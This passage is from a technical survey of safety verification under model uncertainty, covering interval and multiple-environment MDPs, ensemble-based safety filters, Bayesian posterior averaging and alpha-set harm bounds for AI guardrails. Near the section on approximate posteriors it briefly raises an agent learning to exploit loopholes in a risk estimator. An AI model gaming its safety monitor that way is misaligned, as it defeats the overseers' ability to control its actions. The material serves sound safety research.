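An unvisited state matters much less if the system would rarely enter it. If the robot follows the same policy as in the logs and didn't enter some state in 1,000 independent trips, the exact 95% upper bound on the probability of entering it during the next trip is 0.0030, so that state can add at most 0.0030 to λ. The large contributions come from states that the new policy enters but the old one didn't, possibly because they were dangerous. Kueffner and colleagues assume that their program may explore unsafe states, as it could in a simulator. With a fixed set of logs, the bounds are still valid but may stay far apart.

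Unseen transitions cause a further problem when the specification has no deadline. A failure rate of up to 0.0030 per trip allows a 26% chance of at least one failure in 100 trips, and over an unlimited number of trips, failure is certain in the worst case. The true rate may be zero, but no finite number of clean trips can establish that. Engineers therefore need knowledge from outside the data. They may know from the design which transitions are possible, or they may know a minimum probability for every possible transition. If they know such a minimum, they can use part of β to show that the next states already seen leave too little probability for another one.

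### Known links between probabilities

Separate intervals don't use what engineers know about how the probabilities are related. If the same type of brake works the same way at ten junctions, and each junction has 100 clean tests, ten separate intervals each have an upper bound of 0.052. Pooling the tests gives a single interval that is based on 1,000 trials and uses the whole of β, which lowers the upper bound to 0.0030.

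Pooling requires the probabilities to be equal. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) also uses looser relationships between probabilities. It starts from a parametric MDP, in which each transition probability is a known formula with unknown parameters. In its introductory example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and the probability of success at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The engineers know the weights v₁ and v₂ for every position but not the channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂.

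The method first computes an interval for each distinct formula, dividing β among them. It then keeps only the parameter values that place every formula within its interval. Suppose one transition has probability θ, another has probability 1 − θ, and the data give the interval [0.4, 0.7] for both. The second interval means that θ lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so the method keeps values of θ in [0.4, 0.6]. Combining the intervals uses no more of β, because whenever all the original intervals are right, the true parameters are among the values kept.

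The smaller set is usually not rectangular, so finding its exact worst case is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest value that each formula can still take and use these as bounds in an ordinary interval MDP. This loses some of the links but keeps the guarantee.

Tests of the method covered six benchmarks in three sizes each. They used 100,000 simulated runs, with actions chosen uniformly at random, and β = 0.001. The comparison method already pooled the data for identical formulas. For two of the benchmarks, the table shows the bounds on the probability that the best policy succeeds.

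| Benchmark | States | Pooling only | With links between formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, 50 × 50 grid | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Mars rover, 125 × 125 grid | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Aircraft avoidance, 50 × 10 grid | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Aircraft avoidance, 200 × 40 grid | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |

On the smaller rover grid, the worst-case probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.512 with the same data. The zeros in the pooling column may come from positions that a randomly moving rover seldom reaches. Links help most there, because observations elsewhere limit the same parameters and can narrow the interval for a formula the rover never sampled. A tighter version of the method, which lets the adversary choose parameter values separately for each state and action, timed out after two hours on all three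 rover grids.

The gain depends on the formulas being correct. Sometimes no parameter values satisfy all the limits, and the set is empty. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most β, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty set as evidence against the assumed structure and go back to the original intervals. A wrong formula can also leave a small, nonempty set that excludes the true MDP, and the engineers then have no sign of the error.

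## Can a short list of models stand in for all the plausible ones?

Engineers can also preserve the links between probabilities by writing out a few complete models, such as A, B and C for the warehouse. Each model fixes every probability, so the verifier never combines the busy aisle from one with the slippery floor from another. Raskin and Sankur (2014) formally defined such lists in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. A multiple-environment MDP has one set of states, one set of actions, and a finite list of environments, each with its own transition probabilities. The system can see its current state but not which environment it is in, and the environment never changes during a run. A single policy has to work in every environment. Their example is a treatment that must suit two populations of patients when doctors can't tell which population a patient belongs to.

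### Why a safe policy may need memory

A robot at a junction has to enter either the left or the right aisle. In environment L, the left aisle is crowded, and a robot that enters it hits someone with probability 0.1, while the right aisle is empty. Environment R is the mirror image. Always turning left gives a worst-case harm probability of 0.1, and tossing a coin gives 0.05 in both environments.

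The robot can do better by first watching from a safe spot. If two out of three people at the junction come from the crowded aisle, the robot can count how many come from each aisle and then enter the one fewer people came from.

| People counted | Chance of entering the crowded aisle | Harm probability in either environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.026 |
| 7 | 0.173 | 0.017 |
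| 15 | 0.088 | 0.009 |

With a limit of 0.02, counting seven people is enough. But the robot has to remember the count, because its position at the junction is the same whatever it has seen so far.

If a check assumes rectangularity, watching the aisles first does not improve the bound. The adversary can send people out of the left aisle while the robot counts, then make the right aisle the crowded one, so the bound stays at 0.1 however long the robot waits. Raskin and Sankur make this objection to the independence assumption in earlier work on uncertain MDPs. They argue that it ignores what the system learns along the way, so its guarantees tend to be overly pessimistic.

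How much a policy can learn depends on the environments. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two card games. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The player may draw a card, look at it and shuffle it back in as often as they like, and once 51 different cards have appeared, they know which one is missing. In the second, the deck has an extra copy of one card. Enough draws make a wrong guess about which card is duplicated as unlikely as the player wishes, but never impossible. The junction is like the second game, because no number of passers-by can rule out either environment.

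### The cost of finding such a policy

As with robust MDPs, checking a finished policy is easier than finding a good one. If the policy's memory is finite, the verifier only has to treat that memory as part of the state and check each environment in turn.

If the specification allows no harm at all, it matters only whether each transition is possible, not how likely it is. The algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues looks for transitions that would rule out at least one environment. For each, it solves the smaller problem with the remaining environments and marks the next state as safe or unsafe. It then merges the environments into one MDP that allows every transition possible in any of them, and looks for a policy that never reaches an unsafe state. The running time grows exponentially with the number of environments, because each subset may need its own solution. Ten environments have 1,024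 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion.

Specifications that permit a small probability of harm are harder still. Raskin and Sankur prove that deciding whether some policy can meet given probabilities is NP-hard, even with two environments and no loops except in states where the run has ended. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) improves the best known method for approximating the optimal worst-case value. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards before a deadline. The table summarises the results, with PSPACE denoting the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

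| Task | Known difficulty |
|---|---|
| Avoid all harm in every environment | PSPACE-complete, but polynomial time for a fixed number of environments |
| Meet given harm probabilities | NP-hard already for two environments |
| Approximate the best worst-case probability | Polynomial memory if the input writes probabilities in unary, otherwise exponential memory |
| Reach a given worst-case reward before a deadline | PSPACE-complete |
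| The same, using only the current state and the time | Between NP and PSPACE (complete for the existential theory of the reals) |

These results are still better than those for partially observable MDPs, where parts of the state can stay hidden throughout and no algorithm can solve the approximation problem in general.

Bordais and Raskin also prove a link between the worst case and averages. Each prior over the environments has a best average value that a policy can achieve, and the lowest of these equals the best worst-case value. At the junction, even odds produce this minimum. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) warns that a more lopsided prior can hide a danger. If the prior gives L a probability of 0.95, always turning right has an average harm probability of only 0.005, even though the probability in R is 0.1.

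### What lies between the listed models

A worst case over a list covers only the models on the list. In the drone example, harm required a gust followed by calm, which has probability p(1 − p). If the engineers think p may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and list only the two extremes, the verifier computes 0.09 for both. At p = 0.5, which they left out, the probability is 0.25.

The list covers the case where one of its models is picked at random before the run starts, because an average of the listed values cannot exceed the highest. That case differs from a model in which p is 0.5 at both moments, even though a gust is equally likely at the first moment in both.

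Extending the bound to unlisted models requires a further argument. Sometimes the probability of harm never falls as any unknown probability rises, as in the warehouse shortcut. A bound for the model with all the highest values then holds for the rest. Otherwise, engineers can use how close each unlisted model is to a listed one. If two models never differ by more than d in the probability of any event at the next step, then under the same policy their probabilities of harm within H steps differ by at most H × d.

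For the drone, every value of p between 0.1 and 0.9 is within 0.01 of one on a list of 40 evenly spaced values. The highest harm probability for the listed values is about 0.25, and the landing takes two steps, so the bound for the whole range is 0.25 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.27. With three unrelated unknown probabilities, the same spacing requires 40³ = 64,000 models. A short list can therefore cover a whole range only if there are few unknowns or the engineers know where the worst case lies. If they draw environments at random instead, they can make a statistical claim about other environments from the same source.

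### Ensembles of learned world models

Nobody can write out the transition probabilities for a robot that sees through a camera, so engineers train a neural network to predict the results of the robot's actions. An ensemble is a list of such networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting values. The networks tend to make similar predictions where the data are plentiful. Their predictions can differ more elsewhere because the data constrain them less, and engineers use this disagreement as a warning that the predictions may be unreliable.

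Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter on this idea, called UNISafe. An encoder compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and a world model predicts the next latent state. A separate ensemble makes the same prediction, with each member giving a probability distribution. The disagreement score is

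H(average of the members' distributions) − average of H(each member's distribution),

where H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz measures how spread out a distribution is. If all members give the same wide distribution, the score is zero, because the spread then reflects chance and not ignorance. If five members give equally wide distributions that don't overlap at all, the score is log 5, or about 1.6.

Seo and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which calibrates a cutoff on held-out data. For example, with 100 held-out recordings and an allowance of 5%, the engineers find the level that each recording's score exceeds in at most 5% of its steps. They sort the 100 levels and take the 96th smallest as the threshold. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 95% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar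 situations, but not how often the filter misses a dangerous situation.

The filter treats any transition with a score above the threshold as a failure, just like a known accident. It uses futures that the world model generates to learn how close the robot will come to failure from each state if the robot acts as safely as it can from then on. When the robot's ordinary policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state. If that state leaves enough safety margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over.

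In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data were 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts, and the test used 1,000 random starting positions. The table shows some of the filters that Seo and colleagues compared.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
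| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and variance of the members' predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| Known failures and the score above (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate. The variance filter failed slightly less often, but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. In a simpler simulation with a car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the threshold was 0.3 higher. In Jenga games with a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures only.

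A failure rate of 20% is far above the limits in the earlier examples, and Seo and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the whole filter. They also acknowledge that predictions can be wrong in situations the filter classifies as familiar.

### When all the members are wrong together

Agreement among the listed models is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models fails to predict a type of danger in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, all five fail together in one case out of 100,000. If half of each model's mistakes come from a blind spot that all five share, they fail together in about 5% of cases, and adding more models barely changes this.

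The models in an ensemble can share blind spots in many ways. Five networks trained on the warehouse's quiet-hour logs may all predict that the robot stops normally at a change of shift, because the logs contain no examples of the slippery floor. The networks may also use the same encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, in which case a filter has to treat them identically. If the encoder discards the shine of a wet floor, none of the networks can respond to it.

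In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) measured the problem in a published world model of a four-legged robot. The model's five members share 89% of their parameters. Their disagreement ranked predictions by reliability well, and its rank correlation with the actual error over 100 steps was 0.90. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. A well-calibrated band of one standard deviation should contain 68% of errors, but the band based on their disagreement contained 16% after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

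This was partly because the program fed the members' average prediction back to all of them at every step, which kept them from drifting apart. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the figure at 100 steps to 33%. In Singh's own versions of the model, training five entirely separate networks roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement, but the networks were still overconfident. Singh tested only one robot with one gait.

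Disagreement among models can fail even to rank predictions by their error away from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), Vakalis compared the disagreement among five networks that share an image encoder with their prediction error. The rank correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task and 0.027 when they were random. Disagreement tracked error better in two other families of models, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 in a separate test.

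Long predictions can also become less accurate while disagreement between the models falls. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated control tasks to study the type of world model that UNISafe uses. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions had drifted back towards situations common in the training data, where the models agree. UNISafe is partly protected because it counts a single step above the disagreement threshold as a failure, but this helps only if disagreement crosses the threshold before the predictions drift.

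Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its warning threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. When the errors grow, it considers a wider range of possible next states and chooses its action as if the most dangerous one will occur. In this test, it steered the car away in time.

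They also tested both filters on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded throws that had missed. Both rescued many of the throws in which the tomato was jerked out of the dustpan. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The new filter has no formal safety guarantee either, and it can react only after the world model has made a wrong prediction.

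## What does averaging over a Bayesian posterior guarantee?

A worst-case check gives a model with a posterior weight of 0.01 as much influence as one with a weight of 0.90. The posterior average uses the weights. It multiplies each model's probability of harm by that model's posterior probability and adds up the results:

λ = Σ P(m | D) · h(m), over all models m,

where D stands for the data. For the warehouse shortcut, this gives

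0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0038.

The result is below the limit of 0.02, so the verifier permits the shortcut that the worst-case check blocked. Model C contributes 0.002, more than half of the total, although its weight is only 1%. The average includes the dangerous model, but it depends heavily on a small weight that the engineers may not know well.

### Three statements about one posterior

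A low posterior average is easy to mistake for a stronger claim, so the table compares it with two other statements engineers might make from the same posterior.

| Statement | Value for the shortcut | Within the limit of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| The average harm probability is below the limit | 0.0038 | Yes |
| With posterior probability 95%, the harm probability is below the limit | 0.01 | Yes |
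| The harm probability is below the limit in every model with posterior support | 0.2 | No |

The second value is 0.01 because models A and B together have 99% of the weight, and B gives the higher harm probability. If the engineers demanded 99.5% instead of 95%, they would need to include model C, and the value would rise to 0.2. Statements of this second type are common in software assessment. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the standard approach, in which an assessor runs n tests without a failure and then computes the posterior probability that the failure rate is at most some bound.

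The 95% statement doesn't reflect how likely harm is under the models in the remaining 5%. If harm were certain under model C, the second value would still be 0.01, but the average would rise from 0.0038 to 0.0118. The average implies only a weak version of the 95% statement. By Markov's inequality, an average of 0.0038 means that models with a harm probability of 0.02 or more have at most 19% of the weight. To show from the average alone that models below 0.02 have at least 95% of the weight, the engineers would need an average of 0.001 or less.

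### Bayesian verification of parametric models

Engineers often have a model with unknown parameters instead of a short list of models. *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2016) shows how to compute the posterior probability that such a model meets its specification. A Markov chain is an MDP with a fixed policy, leaving only random transitions.

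For the drone landing beside a footpath, the probability of harm is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a gust. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the same p applies throughout.

1. The verifier finds the parameter values for which the specification holds. Here p(1 − p) is at most 0.2 if p is below 0.276 or above 0.724. For larger models, PRISM expresses the probability as a ratio of polynomials in the parameters and sorts regions of parameter values into those that meet the specification and those that don't.
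2. The verifier updates a prior on the data. The usual prior for transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. A uniform prior for p counts as one gust and one calm moment. If the engineers then record 3 gusts in 20 moments, the totals become 4 and 18.
3. The verifier integrates the posterior over the values found in the first step. In practice, it draws many values from the posterior and counts the share that meet the specification. For the drone, the result is about 0.87.

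The drone therefore fails a 95% requirement, even though its posterior average is only 0.14. With 30 gusts in 200 moments, the proportion would be the same, but the posterior probability of meeting the limit would exceed 99.9%. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) notes that data move the posterior more when the prior has fewer imaginary observations.

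Polgreen and colleagues tested their method on a small chain that met its specification only if a parameter exceeded 0.5. They compared it with statistical model checking, which judges whole runs and discards those too short to show either success or failure. Their method counts every transition that involves an unknown parameter, and it needed about a tenth of the data. This advantage would disappear in a large chain where the system reaches such a transition only after many steps. Both methods did poorly when the parameter's true value was near 0.5. If it lies exactly at 0.5, about half of the posterior falls on each side of it, however much data the engineers collect.

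In a follow-up, *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017) let the program choose actions during data collection. It predicts how each policy's data would change the posterior probability and picks the policy likely to move that probability furthest from 0.5. In simulations, the answer settled faster than with randomly chosen actions, except near the boundary.

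### Percentile criteria

The drone calculation starts from a limit on harm and finds the confidence. A percentile criterion starts from the confidence and finds the best limit, usually while choosing the policy as well. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied such criteria for rewards. Written for harm, the problem is to find the policy π with the smallest λ for which

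P(h(m, π) ≤ λ | D) ≥ 0.95,

where h(m, π) is the probability of harm under model m and policy π. Investors know the same idea as value at risk.

Delage and Mannor found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are intractable. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the parameters. Delage and Mannor also proposed an approximation whose error bound shrinks with the square root of N, the number of observations for the least-observed state-action pair. If one pair has only ten observations, having a thousand of every other pair doesn't improve the bound.

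*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead applies the worst-case methods to a 95% credible set. The resulting bound also holds with posterior probability of at least 95%, but it can be higher than necessary if the set is poorly chosen. For the shortcut, a set with models A and B gives a bound of 0.01, and a set with all three models gives 0.2.

### Why use the average?

Suppose 100,000 warehouses have the same logs, and the prior is right about how often each model applies. If each warehouse makes one trip, the 90,000 described by model A have about 90 accidents, the 9,000 described by model B also have about 90, and the 1,000 described by model C have about 200. That makes about 380 accidents in 100,000 trips, or 0.0038 per trip. Engineers who accept the prior but give any other probability of an accident on the next trip contradict their beliefs. More generally,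 *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) explains that Bayesian inference is automatically calibrated when averaged over cases drawn from the prior, so calibration becomes a concern only if the prior, the data model or the computation might be wrong.

Averaging also lets the verifier permit useful actions without ignoring warning signs. Suppose the robot is waiting at the aisle and sees one person step out. This observation is 40 times as likely under model C as under model A, so C's weight rises from 1% to 18%. The average rises to 0.041, and the verifier now blocks the shortcut. A worst-case check over the same three models would have blocked the shortcut both before and after the observation.

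*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* tested posterior averaging in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten features, known to the agent, and a hidden list of zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 actions. The guardrail blocked any action whose average probability of an explosion exceeded a cutoff. Across 10,000 games, there were no explosions with strict cutoffs and many with looser ones. At a cutoff of 0.1, even a guardrail that knew the hidden list, and so had the right model, allowed many explosions. The conditions favoured averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior.

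Some AI safety researchers want to use such averages on a much larger scale. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would answer questions by averaging the predictions of all possible theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a version with a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the system stayed silent. They prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and the rarity of such predictors. But they define danger relative to the posterior and leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

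### Dependence on the prior

If the engineers had started with ten times higher odds for model C, the average for the shortcut would be exactly 0.02, and any higher odds would reverse the decision. People can easily disagree by a factor of ten about something they have rarely seen.

More data usually reduce such disagreements, but only about the situations that the data cover. Suppose the robot requests the shortcut at a change of shift, for which there are no logged crossings. The average harm probability then depends entirely on the prior. With independent uniform priors, the probabilities that a person steps out and that the robot fails to stop both average 0.5, so the average harm probability is 0.25 and the verifier blocks the shortcut. Other engineers might assume that a change of shift resembles the quiet hours and choose independent priors with averages of 0.01 and 0.1. The average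 harm probability is then 0.001, and the verifier permits the shortcut.

Priors can matter even after thousands of relevant tests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered how much testing would be needed for a posterior probability of about 0.99 that a program will handle its next 46 demands without failure. They compared a uniform prior for the failure rate with a cautious one. Each of three ranges has the same probability under both priors: rates below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴.

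| Failures during testing | Tests needed with the uniform prior | Tests needed with the cautious prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The uniform prior spreads 99.99% of its probability evenly over failure rates between 10⁻⁴ and 1, and a few thousand clean tests rule out nearly all of that range. The cautious prior puts the same 99.99% on a single failure rate, chosen to make the claim as hard to support as possible. In the first row, that rate is about 0.00024, which is low enough that ruling it out takes tens of thousands of tests but high enough to threaten the claim. This is the most cautious prior for an assessor who can justify the three probabilities but nothing more detailed, and Salako and Muhammad don't present it as anyone's actual belief.

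### When the correct model is in the minority

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses a committee to illustrate another objection. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions amounts to a vote, so the committee may approve a dangerous action if the member with the correct theory predicts harm and most of the others don't. In the warehouse, if model C is true, the real probability of harm is more than 50 times the averaged probability.

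If the prior deserves trust, this will rarely happen, since a weight of 1% means that C is probably false. That is a good reason to average if 380 accidents in 100,000 trips would be acceptable. But the specification may limit the risk in the aisle that the robot is actually in, and a low average doesn't establish that this limit holds. To establish that, the verifier would have to use the highest risk that any hypothesis predicts, or at least the highest that any still plausible hypothesis predicts.

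### Errors in approximate posteriors

For large models, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Drawing samples from it works well for common outcomes, but a sample may miss a rare and dangerous model. A verifier that draws 100 models from the shortcut's posterior has a 37% chance of missing model C, in which case the estimated average would be about 0.002, half the correct value. Samplers for complicated posteriors move step by step from one set of parameter values to another, and *Variational bagging* (2025) notes that they can fail to explore a posterior with several separate peaks.

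Variational inference is a faster method that picks a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians, and finds the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness penalises an approximation heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but less for leaving out regions where the posterior has some, so the approximation tends to be too narrow. *Bend to Mend* (2025) describes this as a well-documented limitation and warns that 95% intervals from such approximations may contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

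The error can be large. *Variational inference via radial transport* (Ghafourpour, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test distribution in which one variable lies more than 2 away from zero with probability 0.317. The Gaussian approximation put this probability at 0. The paper's own correction raised it to 0.214 in the 25-dimensional version, still about a third too low. An approximation can therefore miss outcomes that aren't rare, but this distribution is artificial and notoriously difficult, so the figures don't show how large the error would be for a real harm predictor.

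Some newer methods skip the posterior over models and start from a system that predicts future observations directly. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) finds that these methods' conclusions about extreme outcomes are especially sensitive to errors in that system.

Bengio and colleagues suggest adding safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. For example, if engineers know that the approximate average is at most 0.005 too low, they can reduce the limit from 0.02 to 0.015. Such a bound is difficult to find, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists correcting for approximation errors as an open problem. It also raises the possibility that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A margin based on the typical error would then be too small, because the agent would tend to propose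 the actions whose risk the verifier underestimates most.

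## Can a verifier rely on the most cautious model that is still plausible?

A verifier can keep only the models that the data leave plausible and use the highest harm probability among them. This is a compromise between averaging over the posterior and taking the worst case over every conceivable model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and others prove bounds of this kind, first for independent data and then for data in general. The bounds assume that the true environment is one of the models considered (realizability) and that its prior probability is above zero.

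### Weighting harm by plausibility

Data are independent if every observation comes from the same fixed source and none affects the next. For such data, the verifier multiplies each model's posterior probability by its harm probability, picks the model with the largest product, and uses that model's harm probability as λ.

For the warehouse shortcut, model C has the largest product, 0.002, compared with 0.0009 for each of the others. The rule selects C, so λ is 0.2 and the verifier refuses the shortcut. The rule uses the products only to choose a model, so C's low weight doesn't dilute the harm probability that the verifier reports, as it would in the posterior average.

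The proof starts from a known result about Bayesian learning. If the data are independent and no two models predict the same distribution of observations, the posterior probability of the true model tends to 1. From some point on, the true model t therefore has the largest weight. If m is the model that the rule selects, then

P(t | D) · h(m) ≥ P(m | D) · h(m) ≥ P(t | D) · h(t).

The first inequality holds because no model has a larger weight than t, and the second because no model has a larger product than m. Dividing by P(t | D) gives h(m) ≥ h(t), so the selected model m is at least as pessimistic as the true model t.

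The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes. Suppose model C is true, but an unlucky run of logs has cut its weight to 0.001. Its product is then only 0.0002, so the rule selects A or B and permits the shortcut. The theorem also excludes models that make the same predictions for all the logged data and differ only in the harm they predict elsewhere, such as at a change of shift.

### Why the true model stays plausible

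A robot's data are rarely independent, because its own choices affect what it sees next. With dependent data, the posterior probability of the true model may never approach 1, but it seldom falls far. The proof that it seldom falls far uses the inverse of this probability.

Suppose only models A and C are under consideration, each has a weight of 0.5, and C is true. The inverse of C's weight starts at 2. The robot then watches the aisle once.

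| Observation | Probability if C is true | New weight of C | New inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | 0.4 | 0.976 | 1.025 |
| Nobody steps out | 0.6 | 0.377 | 2.65 |

The more likely observation counts against the true model. But the expected inverse of the true model's posterior probability after the observation is 0.4 × 1.025 + 0.6 × 2.65 = 2, the same as before it. For any set of models, this inverse is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value.

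Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits how high such a quantity can climb. If the quantity can't go below zero, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The paper compares the quantity to a share price. If the chance were higher, a trader could profit on average by buying the share and waiting for it to reach 20 times the purchase price, which is impossible if the price never rises in expectation. So with probability at least 1 − β, the posterior probability of the true model never falls below β times its prior.

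In general, this limit can't be improved much. Suppose the true model has a prior of 0.01 and gives a particular first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival gives it a probability of 100%. That observation then occurs 5% of the time, and when it does, the true model's weight drops to about 0.0005. Later data can't restore the weight, because the two models agree about everything after the first observation.

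### The α-set

Since the true model rarely loses most of its prior weight, the verifier can drop models with very little weight at a small, known risk. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps a model if

its weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all models ranked above it).

The models that pass form the α-set, and λ is the highest harm probability that any of them gives. With α = 1, only the top-ranked model normally passes. Smaller values of α let more models pass, but the set is always finite, even if the original list is infinite.

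If α is below β times the prior probability of the true model, the true model stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − β. This is because, with at least that probability, its weight never falls below β times its prior, which is more than α, and the sum in brackets is at most 1. As long as the true model is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true harm probability.

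The guarantee covers every moment and every possible action together, because it fails only if the true model leaves the set. Engineers can therefore recompute the bound after each observation, as they can with a confidence sequence. If the verifier computes the set exactly, an agent can't defeat the bound by searching for an action on which the bound is wrong.

In the shortcut example, model B passes if α is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and model C passes if α is at most 0.01. The last column of the table is based on a prior of 1/3 for each of the three models.

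| α | Models in the set | λ | Decision | Confidence in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B | 0.01 | Permitted | 85% |
| 0.016 | A, B | 0.01 | Permitted | 95% |
| 0.005 | A, B, C | 0.2 | Refused | 98.5% |

C's weight has fallen to 3% of its prior. If C is true, the chance of its weight ever falling that far is at most 3%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence can therefore permit the shortcut, but one who wants 98.5% has to refuse it.

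The confidence depends on the prior of a model that nobody can identify. For a model with a prior of 0.02, α = 0.005 gives a confidence of only 75%. Engineers must therefore choose α for the smallest prior among the models they want the guarantee to cover. The prior determines which models count here, rather than how much each one contributes as in the posterior average.

A cruder bound avoids ranking the models. It is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by β times the prior of the true model. For the shortcut at 95% confidence, this gives 0.002 / (0.05 × 1/3) = 0.12. With many models, the divisor becomes tiny and the result can far exceed 1, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability. The researchers therefore recommend the α-set.

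### The exploding-bandit experiment

The researchers tested these rules in the simulated game with explosions described earlier. The agent prefers actions with higher expected rewards but chooses partly at random, and every reward includes random noise. The threshold for an explosion is the average reward of the best of the ten actions, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might.

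The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an action if its estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. One uses the true model, one the posterior average, one the α-set, and one the product of weight and harm. If a guardrail blocks all ten actions, the game ends. The table summarises the results from 10,000 games.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True model | Almost none with strict limits, many with a limit of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
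| Posterior average | None with strict limits, many with looser ones | Generally lower than with the true model |
| α-set, α near 1 | Many, because it rarely blocks anything | Higher, until frequent early explosions reduce it |
| α-set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes more | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes less |
| α-set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
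| Product of weight and harm | Few | Low |

The guardrail with the true model often failed at a limit of 0.1 because the risk accumulates over a game. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in a full game of 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The rule based on the product was very cautious in this game, but its theorem doesn't apply because the agent's choices affect the data, so the data aren't independent.

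These results don't show a clear advantage for the α-set over averaging. At intermediate values of α, the α-set sometimes allowed more explosions and earned less than averaging did. The conditions suited averaging, though.

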